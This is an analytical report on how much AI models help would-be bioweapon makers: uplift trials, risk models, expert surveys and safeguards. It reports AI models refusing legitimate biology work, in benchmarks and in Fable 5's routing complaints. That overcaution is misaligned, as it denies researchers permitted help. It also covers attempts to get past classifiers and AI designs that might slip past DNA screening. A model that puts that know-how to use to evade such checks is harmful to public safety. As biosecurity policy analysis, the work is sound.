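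Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates don't show what people could have done alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues say that their study was too small for statistical conclusions. They argue that researchers shouldn't aim for statistical significance in this kind of work, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation. They would rather record in detail where each person succeeds or fails.

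Observations from the laboratory sessions explain some things that a success rate can't. In early sessions with a version of ChatGPT that used video and audio, the model gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. Volunteers found the video and audio distracting and went back to reading text. The o1 model didn't invent buttons, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. A developer could fix these faults, and a later model without them might help beginners more, even without better knowledge of biology.

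Detailed observation still can't replace a reasonably large comparison between people with and without a model, because without that comparison nobody can tell whether the model helped. Active Site's trial recorded individual steps as well as final results, and the steps were more informative. The two studies had opposite problems with their tasks. Romero-Severson and colleagues found theirs too easy, since people without the model could mostly do it with some help, and they recommend a task that almost nobody can complete without the model. Active Site's core sequence came close to that standard, but too few people in either group completed it for the groups to be compared.

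### Beginners or experts

One objection to both studies is that they tested the wrong people. Experts know what to ask, notice wrong answers and can already do the manual work, so they should benefit from a better model before beginners do. On this view, a developer who waits for beginners to succeed will recognise the danger too late. Past attacks support the objection. Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees, and American investigators blamed a government biodefence scientist for the anthrax letters of 2001.

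The usual reply is that beginners far outnumber experts. If one person in a million would commit mass murder given the means, there would be an average of 300 such people among 300 million Americans and 0.2 among the 200,000 Americans with PhDs in biology. Each expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as each beginner for the two groups to be equally dangerous.

That reply is weak because a factor of 1,500 is plausible. If a beginner has almost no chance of completing a real weapon, an expert could easily have thousands of times the chance. The trial didn't measure the beginner's chance, since the 6% who succeeded completed separate, harmless tasks in a laboratory that someone else had equipped. The calculation also assumes that experts and beginners are equally likely to want to kill, which nobody has established. The reply is a good reason to keep testing beginners, but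 not to test only beginners.

The science graduates covered by CB-1 and High fall between the two and have been neglected. Many of them will have spent months working in a laboratory, while most of Active Site's participants were students who hadn't. As of early December 2026, there appeared to be no published laboratory trial of people with training, nor any repeat of Active Site's trial with 2026 models.

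Experts are harder to test than beginners because they differ so much from one another. One may have three years of experience and another twenty, so a trial that compared two groups of experts would need to be large. Alternatively, each person can work both with and without a model, as Zhang and colleagues did for their written questions. The weakness of this design in a laboratory is that people learn from the first task, and they retain what they learned with the model's help when they do the second without it.

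Indirect evidence on trained people is mixed. Scientists use AI heavily but get less help from it with laboratory experiments, according to a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT described in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. In September 2026, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon's *LabBench* tested AI agents on 20 real decisions from drug discovery and genomics. (LabBench is from the company Gamow Labs and is separate from FutureHouse's LAB-Bench.) The agent saw a project's records up to a certain point and had to choose the next experiment. Graders compared its choice with the laboratory's decision. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41% of the grading criteria.

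The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint was enough to show that they had the relevant knowledge. An expert could give such a hint without thinking about it and a beginner couldn't, which matters for the dispute over whom to test. The benchmark has only 20 tasks, and a laboratory's own decision isn't always the best one, so the scores are rough. But they suggest that the same model may be much more useful to a trained person than a trial with beginners would show.

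### Robots and contractors

An attacker who lacks laboratory skills might try to have robots or other people do the work. Automated laboratories already use robots to move liquids and run large numbers of experiments, and some take instructions over the internet. Contract research companies run experiments with their own staff. Either could in principle carry out a protocol written by a model without the customer doing any laboratory work.

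In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had improved a standard procedure for joining DNA by suggesting experiments that scientists then carried out. In February 2026, the company described connecting GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Over several rounds, the model designed tens of thousands of small reactions, robots ran them, and the cost of producing a protein fell by about 40%. Specialists had set up both problems, which were harmless and had a clear number to improve. The results are strong evidence that a model can refine a process that already works, but weaker evidence that it could guide a beginner through an unfamiliar one.

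Active Site's trial allows a rough estimate of how much robots alone would have helped its participants. A perfect robot would have brought success to everyone who had a sound design but made mistakes carrying it out. In joining DNA, that would have raised the number of successes from 12 to at most 29 of the 77 people with models. The other 31 who had requested materials had designs that couldn't work, and the robot would have reproduced their mistakes. Automation removes manual errors, so it makes the accuracy of the model's advice more important.

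A person or an AI system also has to decide what to do when an experiment fails. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, reviews systems that propose a hypothesis, test it and revise it. Laboratories have confirmed findings from several of these systems, but she calls the full cycle "still often anecdotal". Progress has been faster in mathematics because a computer can check a proposed answer at almost no cost, while each biological test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. OpenAI likewise says that agents need to interpret such evidence reliably before they can contribute to laboratory research.

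A contractor provides judgement as well as manual skill, so it could make up for more of an attacker's inexperience than a robot could. But hiring one also raises the chance of discovery, because its scientists may recognise what they are making or ask why a customer with no institution wants it. An attacker could divide the work among several companies so that none of them sees the whole, but would then have to plan the parts and put them together, and models are getting better at that kind of planning.

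## Estimating the risk from the test results

None of these trials measures how likely it is that anyone will be killed. A developer deciding how much to spend on safeguards also needs to know how many people would attempt an attack and how much damage a successful one would do.

### From uplift to expected harm

The usual way to combine these things is to multiply them:

$$H = N \times a \times s \times D$$

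Here $N$ is the number of people who want to cause mass harm, $a$ is the share of them who try in a given year, $s$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $D$ is the average damage from a successful attempt, for example in deaths. $H$ is the expected harm per year. It is an average over many possible years, and in nearly all of them no attack succeeds.

A language model mainly affects $s$. It may also raise $a$, because people are more likely to attempt something they think they can do. It raises $D$ only if it helps attackers make something more harmful than they could without it, and it could lower $D$ by helping defenders develop vaccines or notice an outbreak sooner. It probably has little effect on $N$.

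Suppose, for illustration, that somebody attempts an attack once a decade and each attempt has a 5% chance of success. That gives 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 successes a year, or one every 200 years. If a model makes success 1.4 times as likely, which is roughly the figure from Active Site's trial, the rate rises to 0.007 a year. If twice as many people also try because their odds are better, it rises to 0.014, or one success about every 71 years. If each success kills 100,000 people, expected deaths rise from 500 a year to 700 with the higher chance of success, and to 1,400 with both changes.

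The 1.4 estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 that would put the second result between 0.0037 and 0.013. The estimate also describes a single typical task, whereas an attacker has to complete several. If a model gave the same uplift on three independent tasks, the chance of completing all three would rise by a factor of 2.7.

The frequency of attempts is even less certain. If the true rate is somewhere between one a century and one a year, the starting figure could be anything from 0.0005 to 0.05 successes a year. A model that makes success 1.4 times as likely multiplies that figure by 1.4 wherever it starts, so a developer may have a fair idea of how much a model multiplies the risk without knowing how large the risk is. The ratio is enough to compare two models, but deciding whether a safeguard is worthwhile also requires an estimate of the starting figure, since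 the same uplift would add 20 expected deaths a year at the low end of the range and 2,000 at the high end.

### An estimate for lone attackers

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research non-profit, made one of the few detailed attempts to put real numbers into such a chain. He considered one threat, in which one person or a group of up to five makes a virus and starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Few other attacks could kill so many. Small groups are also among the least able to succeed today, which leaves the most room for a model to help them. The estimate leaves out chemical attacks, state programmes and larger groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, so it is closer to a lower bound on the biological risk than to a total.

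Righetti used six inputs: the number of people, their chance of making the virus, their chance of overcoming practical obstacles, the rate at which they try, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths. His rate of trying combines intent and attempts ($N$ and $a$ in the formula above), and he estimated it separately for three groups. In the table, an arrow marks a change in his main AI scenario. The last row is the product of the four rows above it.

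| Input | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would overcome practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Implied attacks a year | 0.006 → 0.012 | 0.002 → 0.034 | 0.0005 → 0.010 |

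The scenario assumes that, in trials, a model enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a known virus in a laboratory within three months and helps them write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory. Nobody has published a trial of exactly this kind. In Active Site's trial, the 95% interval for the difference between the groups had an upper limit of 6.9 percentage points. This suggests that the models of mid-2025 were below the 10% threshold, although the participants and tasks were different.

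The number of people is the best-documented input. Righetti counted degrees, mostly from American records, scaled the figures up to the whole world, and removed people who could not afford the equipment.

Their chance of making a virus is much harder to estimate. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought even a biologist with a PhD would struggle outside their own specialty, and others thought most novices could manage with online courses. An earlier report had put the chance at 0 to 5% for novices and 55 to 75% for highly skilled people, while answers to a later forecasting survey implied about 1% for novices and 11% for highly skilled people. Righetti also did a rough calculation that assumed 14 steps with a 3% chance of error at each, a rate borrowed from surgery, and got a 65% chance of finishing. He settled on 20% for PhDs and 1% for graduates.

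These percentages depend on how long people keep trying. Righetti estimated from past bomb plots and other cases that about half of attackers give up with each doubling of the time required, so about half of those who put in one month would stop before the end of the second. He checked the pattern against diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. The eight-week limit in Active Site's trial may therefore be less artificial than it looks. But the forecasters expected most of the graduates' successes to come from the few who persist for a year or more, so a model would have to greatly speed up learning to help the majority who quit early.

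The practical obstacles include obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory, avoiding the police and releasing the virus. In one database of attempts to obtain unconventional weapons, 10 of the 48 individuals who sought a biological agent (21%) got one. Righetti used looser comparisons to set outer limits. Two of 32 plots to kill American presidents since the Second World War injured the target, while 18 of 23 elaborate heists succeeded. His summary tables label his estimate for these obstacles as the share of attackers who would be "caught or stopped", but his calculation uses it as the share who succeed. A reader who trusted the label would think about three-quarters of graduates get past the obstacles, when he meant about a quarter.

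The number of people who would try is the least certain input. Righetti found about two cases over 30 years in which science graduates might have pursued an epidemic agent if they could, which is about 0.01 attempts per million graduates a year. Assassination attempts on American presidents are about ten times as frequent. Public records also miss many cases. For one toxin, they show an American case about once every three years, but some specialists told him that more than ten people a year had such intentions. He gave PhDs the highest rate because they are more aware of the possibility and more likely to succeed.

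Righetti put the chance that a release becomes an epidemic at about 20%, and withheld much of his reasoning as too sensitive to publish. He assumed that an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people on average, based on natural epidemics. That average depends heavily on the worst cases. Most of his sources imply an average of 1–4.5 million deaths, but excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the range to 0.4–1.1 million.

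### What the estimate depends on

The three groups together produce about 0.008 attacks a year without the model and 0.056 with it. Multiplying these by the 20% chance that an attack causes an epidemic gives annual risks of 0.16% and 1.1%. Righetti's own figures, from computer simulations that draw each input from a range of values, are 0.15% and 1.05%. The number of people able to make a virus rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people are less likely to try.

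The table is also relevant to the dispute over whether to test beginners or experts. PhDs account for about three-quarters of the attacks in the starting estimate but only about a fifth in the scenario, where science graduates account for three-fifths. If these inputs are roughly right, experts pose the greater danger today, but people with less training would account for most of the danger that such a model would add.

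Part of the increase comes from Righetti's assumption that graduates and others would be twice as willing to try once a model had improved their odds, an assumption no laboratory trial could test. Without that assumption, the same multiplication gives a risk of about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. He found a similar interaction between the inputs for graduates. Raising their laboratory success to 10% left expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising their rate of attempts to one per million left the figure below 33,000, but making both changes raised it above 100,000.

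Uncertainty about a single input can affect the risk estimate more than the AI model does. Righetti estimates that PhDs try at a rate of 0.03 to 3 per million a year. With the other inputs at their central values, the starting risk then ranges from 0.05% to 1.2%, a wider span than the whole effect of the AI scenario. Government agencies with secret records and developers that watch for misuse might be able to narrow the range of attempt rates, but more laboratory trials would not.

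Righetti's estimate of annual deaths rises from 2,000 to 14,000, or to 52,000 if a model also helps attackers find a more dangerous virus. His 90% range is 146 to 35,000 for the estimate of 2,000, and about 1,200 to 305,000 for the estimate of 14,000. He calls these figures expected deaths, but they are medians, the middle results of his simulations. An expected value is an average, and a few simulated catastrophes pull the average well above the median. If the results are lognormal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve, a median of 2,000 with this range corresponds to an average of about 8,000. The average is the right figure for comparing the cost of a safeguard with the lives it might save.

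Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's estimate and gave their own. Their combined medians were somewhat lower, with the annual risk rising from 0.1% to 0.6% and annual deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. The reviewers had read his draft and his numbers before giving theirs, so their estimates support his less than independent ones would. Some of their ranges for the same input didn't overlap. The six specialists' estimate of annual deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000, so they expected the scenario to add about 2,000 deaths a year, compared with his 12,000.

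### Is the information already public?

People who doubt estimates like this often object that a model only repeats what is on the internet. They assume that everything an attacker needs to know is public, that the attacker could find and understand it without a model, and that a model that only repeats public facts therefore doesn't change the chance of success.

Marginal risk, the risk a model adds to the risk that already exists, makes the objection more precise. Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that this is the risk that matters. In the invented example, it is the difference between 0.014 and 0.005 successes a year, or 0.009. The paper is about models with open weights, but the reasoning applies to any model. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of Kapoor and colleagues' method. An analyst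 specifies the threat, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, presents evidence of what the model adds, considers how hard it would be to defend against the addition, and states the remaining uncertainty and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues found that many earlier studies of misuse skipped some of these steps. They thought these studies could not show an increase in risk on their own, although the missing steps did not make them wrong. For biology, they cited the early planning trials by RAND and OpenAI, neither of which found a significant advantage over the internet.

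*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin et al., 2024) similarly concluded at the end of that year that the scientific evidence from the studies and models then available did not support the popular concerns about AI and biological risk. It recommended more rigorous research as models improved. Its conclusion was a fair criticism of some confident warnings, but the early trials were too small to settle the matter, and the models tested are now several generations old.

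The premise that the information is public is mostly true of individual facts but less true of complete instructions. Righetti notes that published protocols may omit details or be scattered across several papers, and experimenters often have to adapt them to their own laboratory by trial and error.

The premise that an attacker could find and understand everything without help is much weaker. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, both groups of novices had the internet, but the group that also had models did far better on the virology test. If publicly available information were enough, the two groups should have scored about the same.

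A model can add to public information by selecting the parts that matter, which creates what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. It can also fit its explanations to what a particular user doesn't understand and correct the user's mistakes, which a textbook or library can't do even if it contains the right answer.

A better version of the objection is that attackers mostly lack practical skill, so even excellent information would not help them much. Active Site's trial partly supports this. But the models' bad advice caused many of the failures at joining DNA, so the argument is stronger for 2025 models than for those of late 2026.

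Marginal risk also depends on the baseline, which is why OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline matters. If ten releases in a row each raised the risk by 7% over the one before, each developer could truthfully call its own contribution small, but the risk would have nearly doubled.

### Barriers outside the model

Even an attacker with perfect instructions needs materials. The main check at this stage is the screening of DNA orders. Many companies that make DNA for laboratories look for dangerous sequences in customers' orders, and some also check who the customer is. They can question or refuse a suspicious order whatever model the buyer used, even one its developer can no longer control.

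Screening lowers the chance of success in the chain. If it stopped half of the attempts in the invented example, the highest figure would fall from 0.014 to 0.007 successes a year, cancelling the effect of the doubled attempts. It would also halve the risk from attackers who use no model.

But this protection is incomplete. When Righetti wrote in 2025, governments had issued screening guidelines, but these were not legally binding and companies applied them unevenly. The experts he consulted thought the barrier was useful but could be overcome. AI may also weaken it. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a warning from researchers at several universities that some biological models can design sequences that screening software might miss. If one AI tool helps an attacker in the laboratory and another helps him get past the supplier's screening,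 the two effects multiply.

Other barriers are less reliable. Most laboratory equipment is ordinary and unregulated, and the authorities discovered one illegal biological laboratory in California only because it had broken building rules. But keeping a makeshift laboratory sterile is difficult, which may be one reason Aum Shinrikyo's biological work failed.

*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes a RAND report of August 2026 that recommended nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. They include restricting the most dangerous biological data, making materials harder to get and watching for signs of misuse. The report also treats preparation for outbreaks as a deterrent, because an attack is less attractive if public health agencies can contain it quickly. Steph Guerra, its lead author, said that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed",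 but argued for several layers of defence because no single one is reliable.

### What experts expect

Since nobody can observe the frequency of such attacks directly, researchers have asked experts to estimate it. The largest such study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. The median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

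The experts also thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a known virus, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if developers also kept their models' weights private and prevented users from getting round the safeguards, and if the law required DNA companies to screen orders and customers. The 0.4% estimate is for all these measures together, so screening alone would reduce the risk by less.

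Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. By their own reasoning, the experts should then have raised their estimates about fivefold. But when the same institute surveyed 77 people some months later, before they knew the results of Active Site's trial, the median for a similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The two groups were not identical, so this doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent, but it does suggest that people are poor at predicting how a test result will change their estimates.

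The forecasters in Parry and colleagues' second survey disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers running from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After learning that models had helped beginners less than expected, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2%. The forecasters also considered an imaginary repeat of the trial in which 25% of beginners succeeded with models and 5% without. This fivefold uplift raised their median only from 0.3% to 0.7%, presumably because they thought other obstacles would remain.

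These forecasters have erred in both directions. The experts in the first study underestimated how quickly models would improve on written tests, while those in the second overestimated how much models would help in the laboratory, so there is no simple way to correct their estimates of the risk of an epidemic. Superforecasters predicted the trial most accurately, but that skill may not carry over to an event so rare that nobody can build up a record of predicting it.

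A survey of American national security specialists attracted more attention in September 2026. According to *AI and the Future of National Security*, the full report from the Institute for Security and Technology (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), it had 111 respondents, but only 25 answered the optional section on whether AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon. Of those 25, 70% (about 17 people) believed that it already does or will within two to three years, including about eight who thought it already does. Another 12% thought it was unlikely ever to do so. Bettelheim and Owens reported the 70% as a share of more than 100 experts.

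Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, and this one was not random. The institute recruited respondents, all in the United States, through professional networks, and acknowledges that they probably see AI as a more important issue than their colleagues do. The question also left "meaningfully" undefined, so someone who thinks the annual risk has risen from 0.1% to 0.15% could give the same answer as someone who thinks it has risen tenfold.

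The written answers are more informative than the percentage. Most respondents to the section accepted that AI can already help design pathogens, but they disagreed about how much this matters. Some thought design was the easy part and that growing, storing and spreading a pathogen remained the real obstacles. Melissa Hopkins, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, said at the launch that security experts seemed to agree about the danger more than the laboratory biologists she talks to (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). But laboratory experience doesn't always make people more sceptical, since the virologists in Parry and colleagues' survey overestimated the beginners' success the most.

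Such surveys are good evidence of what specialists worry about and where they disagree, but poor evidence of the size of the risk. They would be more useful if respondents gave probabilities for events that someone could later check. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026) comes closer to this with nine predictions about how a first major attack might happen, which are specific enough to prove wrong.

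## Adding safeguards, and what they cost researchers

The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey thought safeguards and DNA screening together could remove most of the risk AI adds. But safeguards also stop legitimate work, because a scientist developing a vaccine may ask many of the same questions as an attacker. A developer therefore has to decide how many honest researchers it will turn away for each dangerous request it stops.

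### Where each safeguard acts

Developers build some of the protection into the model itself by rewarding it during training for declining certain requests, which teaches it to decline similar ones. Unlike removing hazardous training data, this leaves the knowledge in the model. The model can also refuse only in part, explaining a subject in general terms and leaving out the details. Refusals can also depend on the user. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make the model decline a wider range of dual-use requests from people OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk.

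A model sometimes misjudges a request, so developers add classifiers as a second check. Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. In 2025 it used one classifier for requests and another for answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that judges each answer together with the request, because the meaning of an answer often depends on the request.

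Running a strong classifier on every exchange takes a lot of computing, and the 2025 system increased computing use by about 23%. The newer one starts with a check that needs little computing and uses signals the model already produces while it writes. Only suspicious exchanges go to a stronger classifier, so the first check can raise many false alarms without refusing anyone. However, harmful exchanges that the first check misses never reach the stronger classifier. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on computer chips for language models, cites an Anthropic estimate that the extra computing is now roughly 1%.

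When a classifier flags a request, the developer can block it or send it to a weaker model. Anthropic chose the second option for Claude Fable 5, which it released to the public in June 2026. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, the version for vetted partners, but adds classifiers for biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and some other subjects. When one of them detects a restricted request in Anthropic's apps, a less capable Claude Opus model answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the user sees a notice, and the conversation stays with the Opus model until the user switches back. The Opus model has its own safeguards and may also refuse. The classifiers also check files and search results, so a paper a researcher uploads can trigger the switch even if the question is harmless.

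Routing makes false alarms less harmful, since the user gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none. A developer can therefore use a broader classifier. Anthropic (2026) said in the system card for the two models that it had put coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner. At first, Fable 5's classifiers blocked almost all biology.

### Why most blocked users are honest

A classifier can block a legitimate request (a false alarm) or allow a dangerous one (a missed case). The table shows both errors for a hypothetical week in which a model receives a million biology requests, 100 of them dangerous. The classifier blocks 95% of the dangerous requests and 1% of the legitimate ones.

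| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | 95 (correct) | 5 (missed cases) | 100 |
| Legitimate requests | 9,999 (false alarms) | 989,901 (correct) | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

This classifier makes the right decision 99% of the time, but about 99% of the requests it blocks are legitimate. Dangerous requests are so rare that the 1% of legitimate requests it wrongly blocks far outnumber the dangerous ones it catches.

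In general, let $b$ be the share of requests that are dangerous, $t$ the share of dangerous requests that the classifier stops, and $f$ the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly stops. The chance that a blocked request is really dangerous is

$$\frac{tb}{tb + f(1-b)}$$

With the invented figures, a blocked request has a 0.9% chance of being dangerous. If the false-alarm rate fell from 1% to 0.05%, there would be about 500 false alarms instead of 9,999, and that chance would rise to 16%. For half the blocked requests to be dangerous, the classifier could wrongly block only about one in 10,500 legitimate requests.

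A developer can reduce false alarms by making the classifier less sensitive, but it will then usually miss more dangerous requests. The right setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In the example, the classifier stops about 105 legitimate requests for each dangerous one. That would be easy to justify if each false alarm delayed a scientist by a few minutes and each missed case carried a real chance of an epidemic, but hard to justify if the blocked scientists lost weeks of work and the attacker could get the same help elsewhere.

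The real value of $b$ is unknown, partly because nobody can count the dangerous requests that every check has missed. The classifier's error rates are easier to measure, since evaluators can test it on requests they have labelled.

### Published error rates

Published false-alarm rates on everyday traffic are low. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers raised the share of requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. In a test with 10,000 artificial attempts to get past the safeguards, they cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Cunningham and colleagues' newer system flagged 0.05% of traffic. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to get past it, and none got answers to all eight test questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's.

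But an overall false-alarm rate can easily hide a high error rate on advanced science, because most everyday traffic has nothing to do with it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the earlier system wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general exam and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder set. If one request in 500 were advanced chemistry, and a classifier blocked 26% of those and nothing else, its overall false-alarm rate would be about 0.05%. Larger classifiers did make fewer of these errors while giving the same protection.

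Three tests from 2026 measured how often models answer dangerous biology questions and how often they refuse harmless ones, mostly using models from before Fable 5. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) gave 52 models 398 questions that a model should refuse to answer for the general public and 144 that it should answer for anyone. The models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the first set and answered between 76.3% and nearly 100% of the second. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the most questions in both sets.

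Most of the harmless questions that the strictest models refused were close to dangerous subjects. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* therefore calls over-refusal a minority problem that a clearer boundary could probably reduce. Some evidence for this comes from July, when Marshall and colleagues retested Gemini 3.1 Pro weeks after its first test. The model refused 73.5% of the dangerous questions, up from 45.5%, and answered almost as many harmless ones as before. Over the same period, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 became more permissive by 15 and 12 percentage points. So a published error rate can go out of date within weeks, even if the model's name stays the same.

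BioTIER's scoring favours strict models in one respect. Of the 398 questions that models are supposed to refuse, 149 concern dual-use research that the team would let verified scientists ask about. A model gets full credit for refusing these, even though a virologist might need the answers for ordinary work.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested requests closer to a scientist's daily work. It used 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differed only in whether the target was an ordinary human protein, a protein from a more dangerous organism, or one from the most tightly regulated category. On average, 19 models refused 20% of the tasks with ordinary human proteins, but 13 of them refused fewer than 7%, while GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%.

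Stricter refusals did not always make a model better at telling these tasks apart. Claude Opus 4.5 already refused every task in the riskiest version, so Opus 4.7 could not improve there. But Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of tasks in the harmless version, up from 32.9% for Opus 4.5. Grok 4.20 separated the versions best, refusing 81.7% of the riskiest and 3% of the harmless. It is debatable whether refusing 81.7% of the riskiest tasks is better or worse than refusing all of them, because even the riskiest version described a legitimate research purpose.

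The third test, *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), gave AI agents whole research tasks with data to analyse. Of these, 61 were routine tasks based on published studies, and 46 were invented tasks that contained a hidden hazard. The test covered 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it use tools. Most combinations refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. The developers' filters caused most of these refusals before the model had examined the data, and alarming vocabulary, such as the names of pathogens, seemed to trigger the filters.

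| Test | Legitimate requests refused | Dangerous requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | 0.38% of traffic, 26.05% of hard chemistry questions | 4.4% of artificial attempts |
| Anthropic's classifiers, 2026 | 0.05% of traffic | No comparable rate |
| BioTIER | About 0% to 23.7% | 3.6% to 94.4% |
| RefusalBench | 0% to 91.5% | 0% to 98.7% (15 separate, clearly harmful requests) |
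| BioSecBench-Refusal | 7% to 74% | 38% to 99% |

Over-refusal rates differ across the three biology tests mainly because the tests contain different kinds of requests. GPT-5.5 answered about 98% or more of BioTIER's harmless questions, but it refused more than half of the harmless protein-design tasks and, in one setup, 44% of the routine research tasks. Many of BioTIER's harmless questions are short and conceptual, while the other two tests consist of requests for practical help. A student with a question about viruses will therefore rarely be refused, but a scientist who designs proteins may be refused every day. In November, the *Beam Model Technical Report* found a similar pattern for students' questions, with each of its 13 models answering at least 97.2% of BioTIER's harmless set.

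The published figures for Fable 5 are harder to interpret. Anthropic said at launch that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions across all subjects. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a new classifier that had reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in testing. It did not give the number of switches before or after, or the share of dangerous requests that the new classifier misses. Without that share, outsiders can't tell whether the new classifier is more precise or the company gave up some protection.

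### What researchers lose

Customers complained as soon as Fable 5 appeared that it refused harmless questions, as Claburn (2026) reported in *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. Biologists had complained about earlier models too. In May 2026, Patrick Boyle, a bioengineer and one of BioSecBench-Refusal's creators, said of his work with leading models that "my daily experience is one of frustration", according to LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*. Boyle and his colleagues work for companies that apply AI to biology, so they have a commercial interest in fewer refusals. Their benchmark's figures are still useful because each routine task comes with a published study showing why a scientist might need it.

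*When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how its author, a researcher, asked one model for help designing a vaccine and was refused. Another developer's model then helped, and the researcher was ready to test the design in the laboratory. The post supports safeguards in principle but questions what this one achieved, since it slightly delayed a legitimate project and would presumably have delayed an attacker no longer. These complaints come mainly from biologists, so for chemists the clearest evidence is the 26% false-alarm rate on hard questions.

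In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra's score on TroubleshootingBench rises by 15 percentage points when refusals count as correct, so the model withheld at least part of its help on about 15% of the questions. Some of the laboratory procedures in the test may be dual-use, so some refusals may have been justified. OpenAI also reports that, across all subjects, Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors and handles harmful ones more safely.

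Refusals do more damage when an agent carries out a long job, because one refusal can stop all the later steps. As an illustration, suppose a job has 50 steps with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each. The chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$$

so about two jobs in five would stop early or continue with a weaker model. Weidener and colleagues cite a study of protein design in which three of six leading models refused every task.

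Even after the August update, Fable 5 was unsuitable for much professional biology. It still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic advised against using it for drug development. Laboratories therefore lost whatever advantage Fable 5 had over Opus 5 on that work. Nobody appears to have measured that loss in days or experiments.

### Time saved and discoveries made

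The most direct evidence of AI's benefit to researchers is *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a survey of 637 American and British scientists. On average, the scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and nearly half used it every day. The estimate covers every use of AI, including writing and programming that a biology classifier would rarely interrupt, so safeguards probably put only part of those seven hours at risk.

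Saving time does not necessarily produce more discoveries. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested ideas had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages, such as testing and checking. Suppose a ten-month project has three months of reading, planning and analysis and seven months of experiments. If AI halves the time spent on reading, planning and analysis, the project still takes eight and a half months. A laboratory that uses the saved time to think of more experiments may only add to its backlog.

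Laboratory results are better evidence of scientific progress. In one experiment, GPT-5 and Ginkgo Bioworks' robots cut the cost of producing a protein by about 40%, while people mostly prepared and loaded materials. Owens reported that in August 2026, Claude designed proteins that attach to 14 chosen targets. Such proteins can be a starting point for new drugs.

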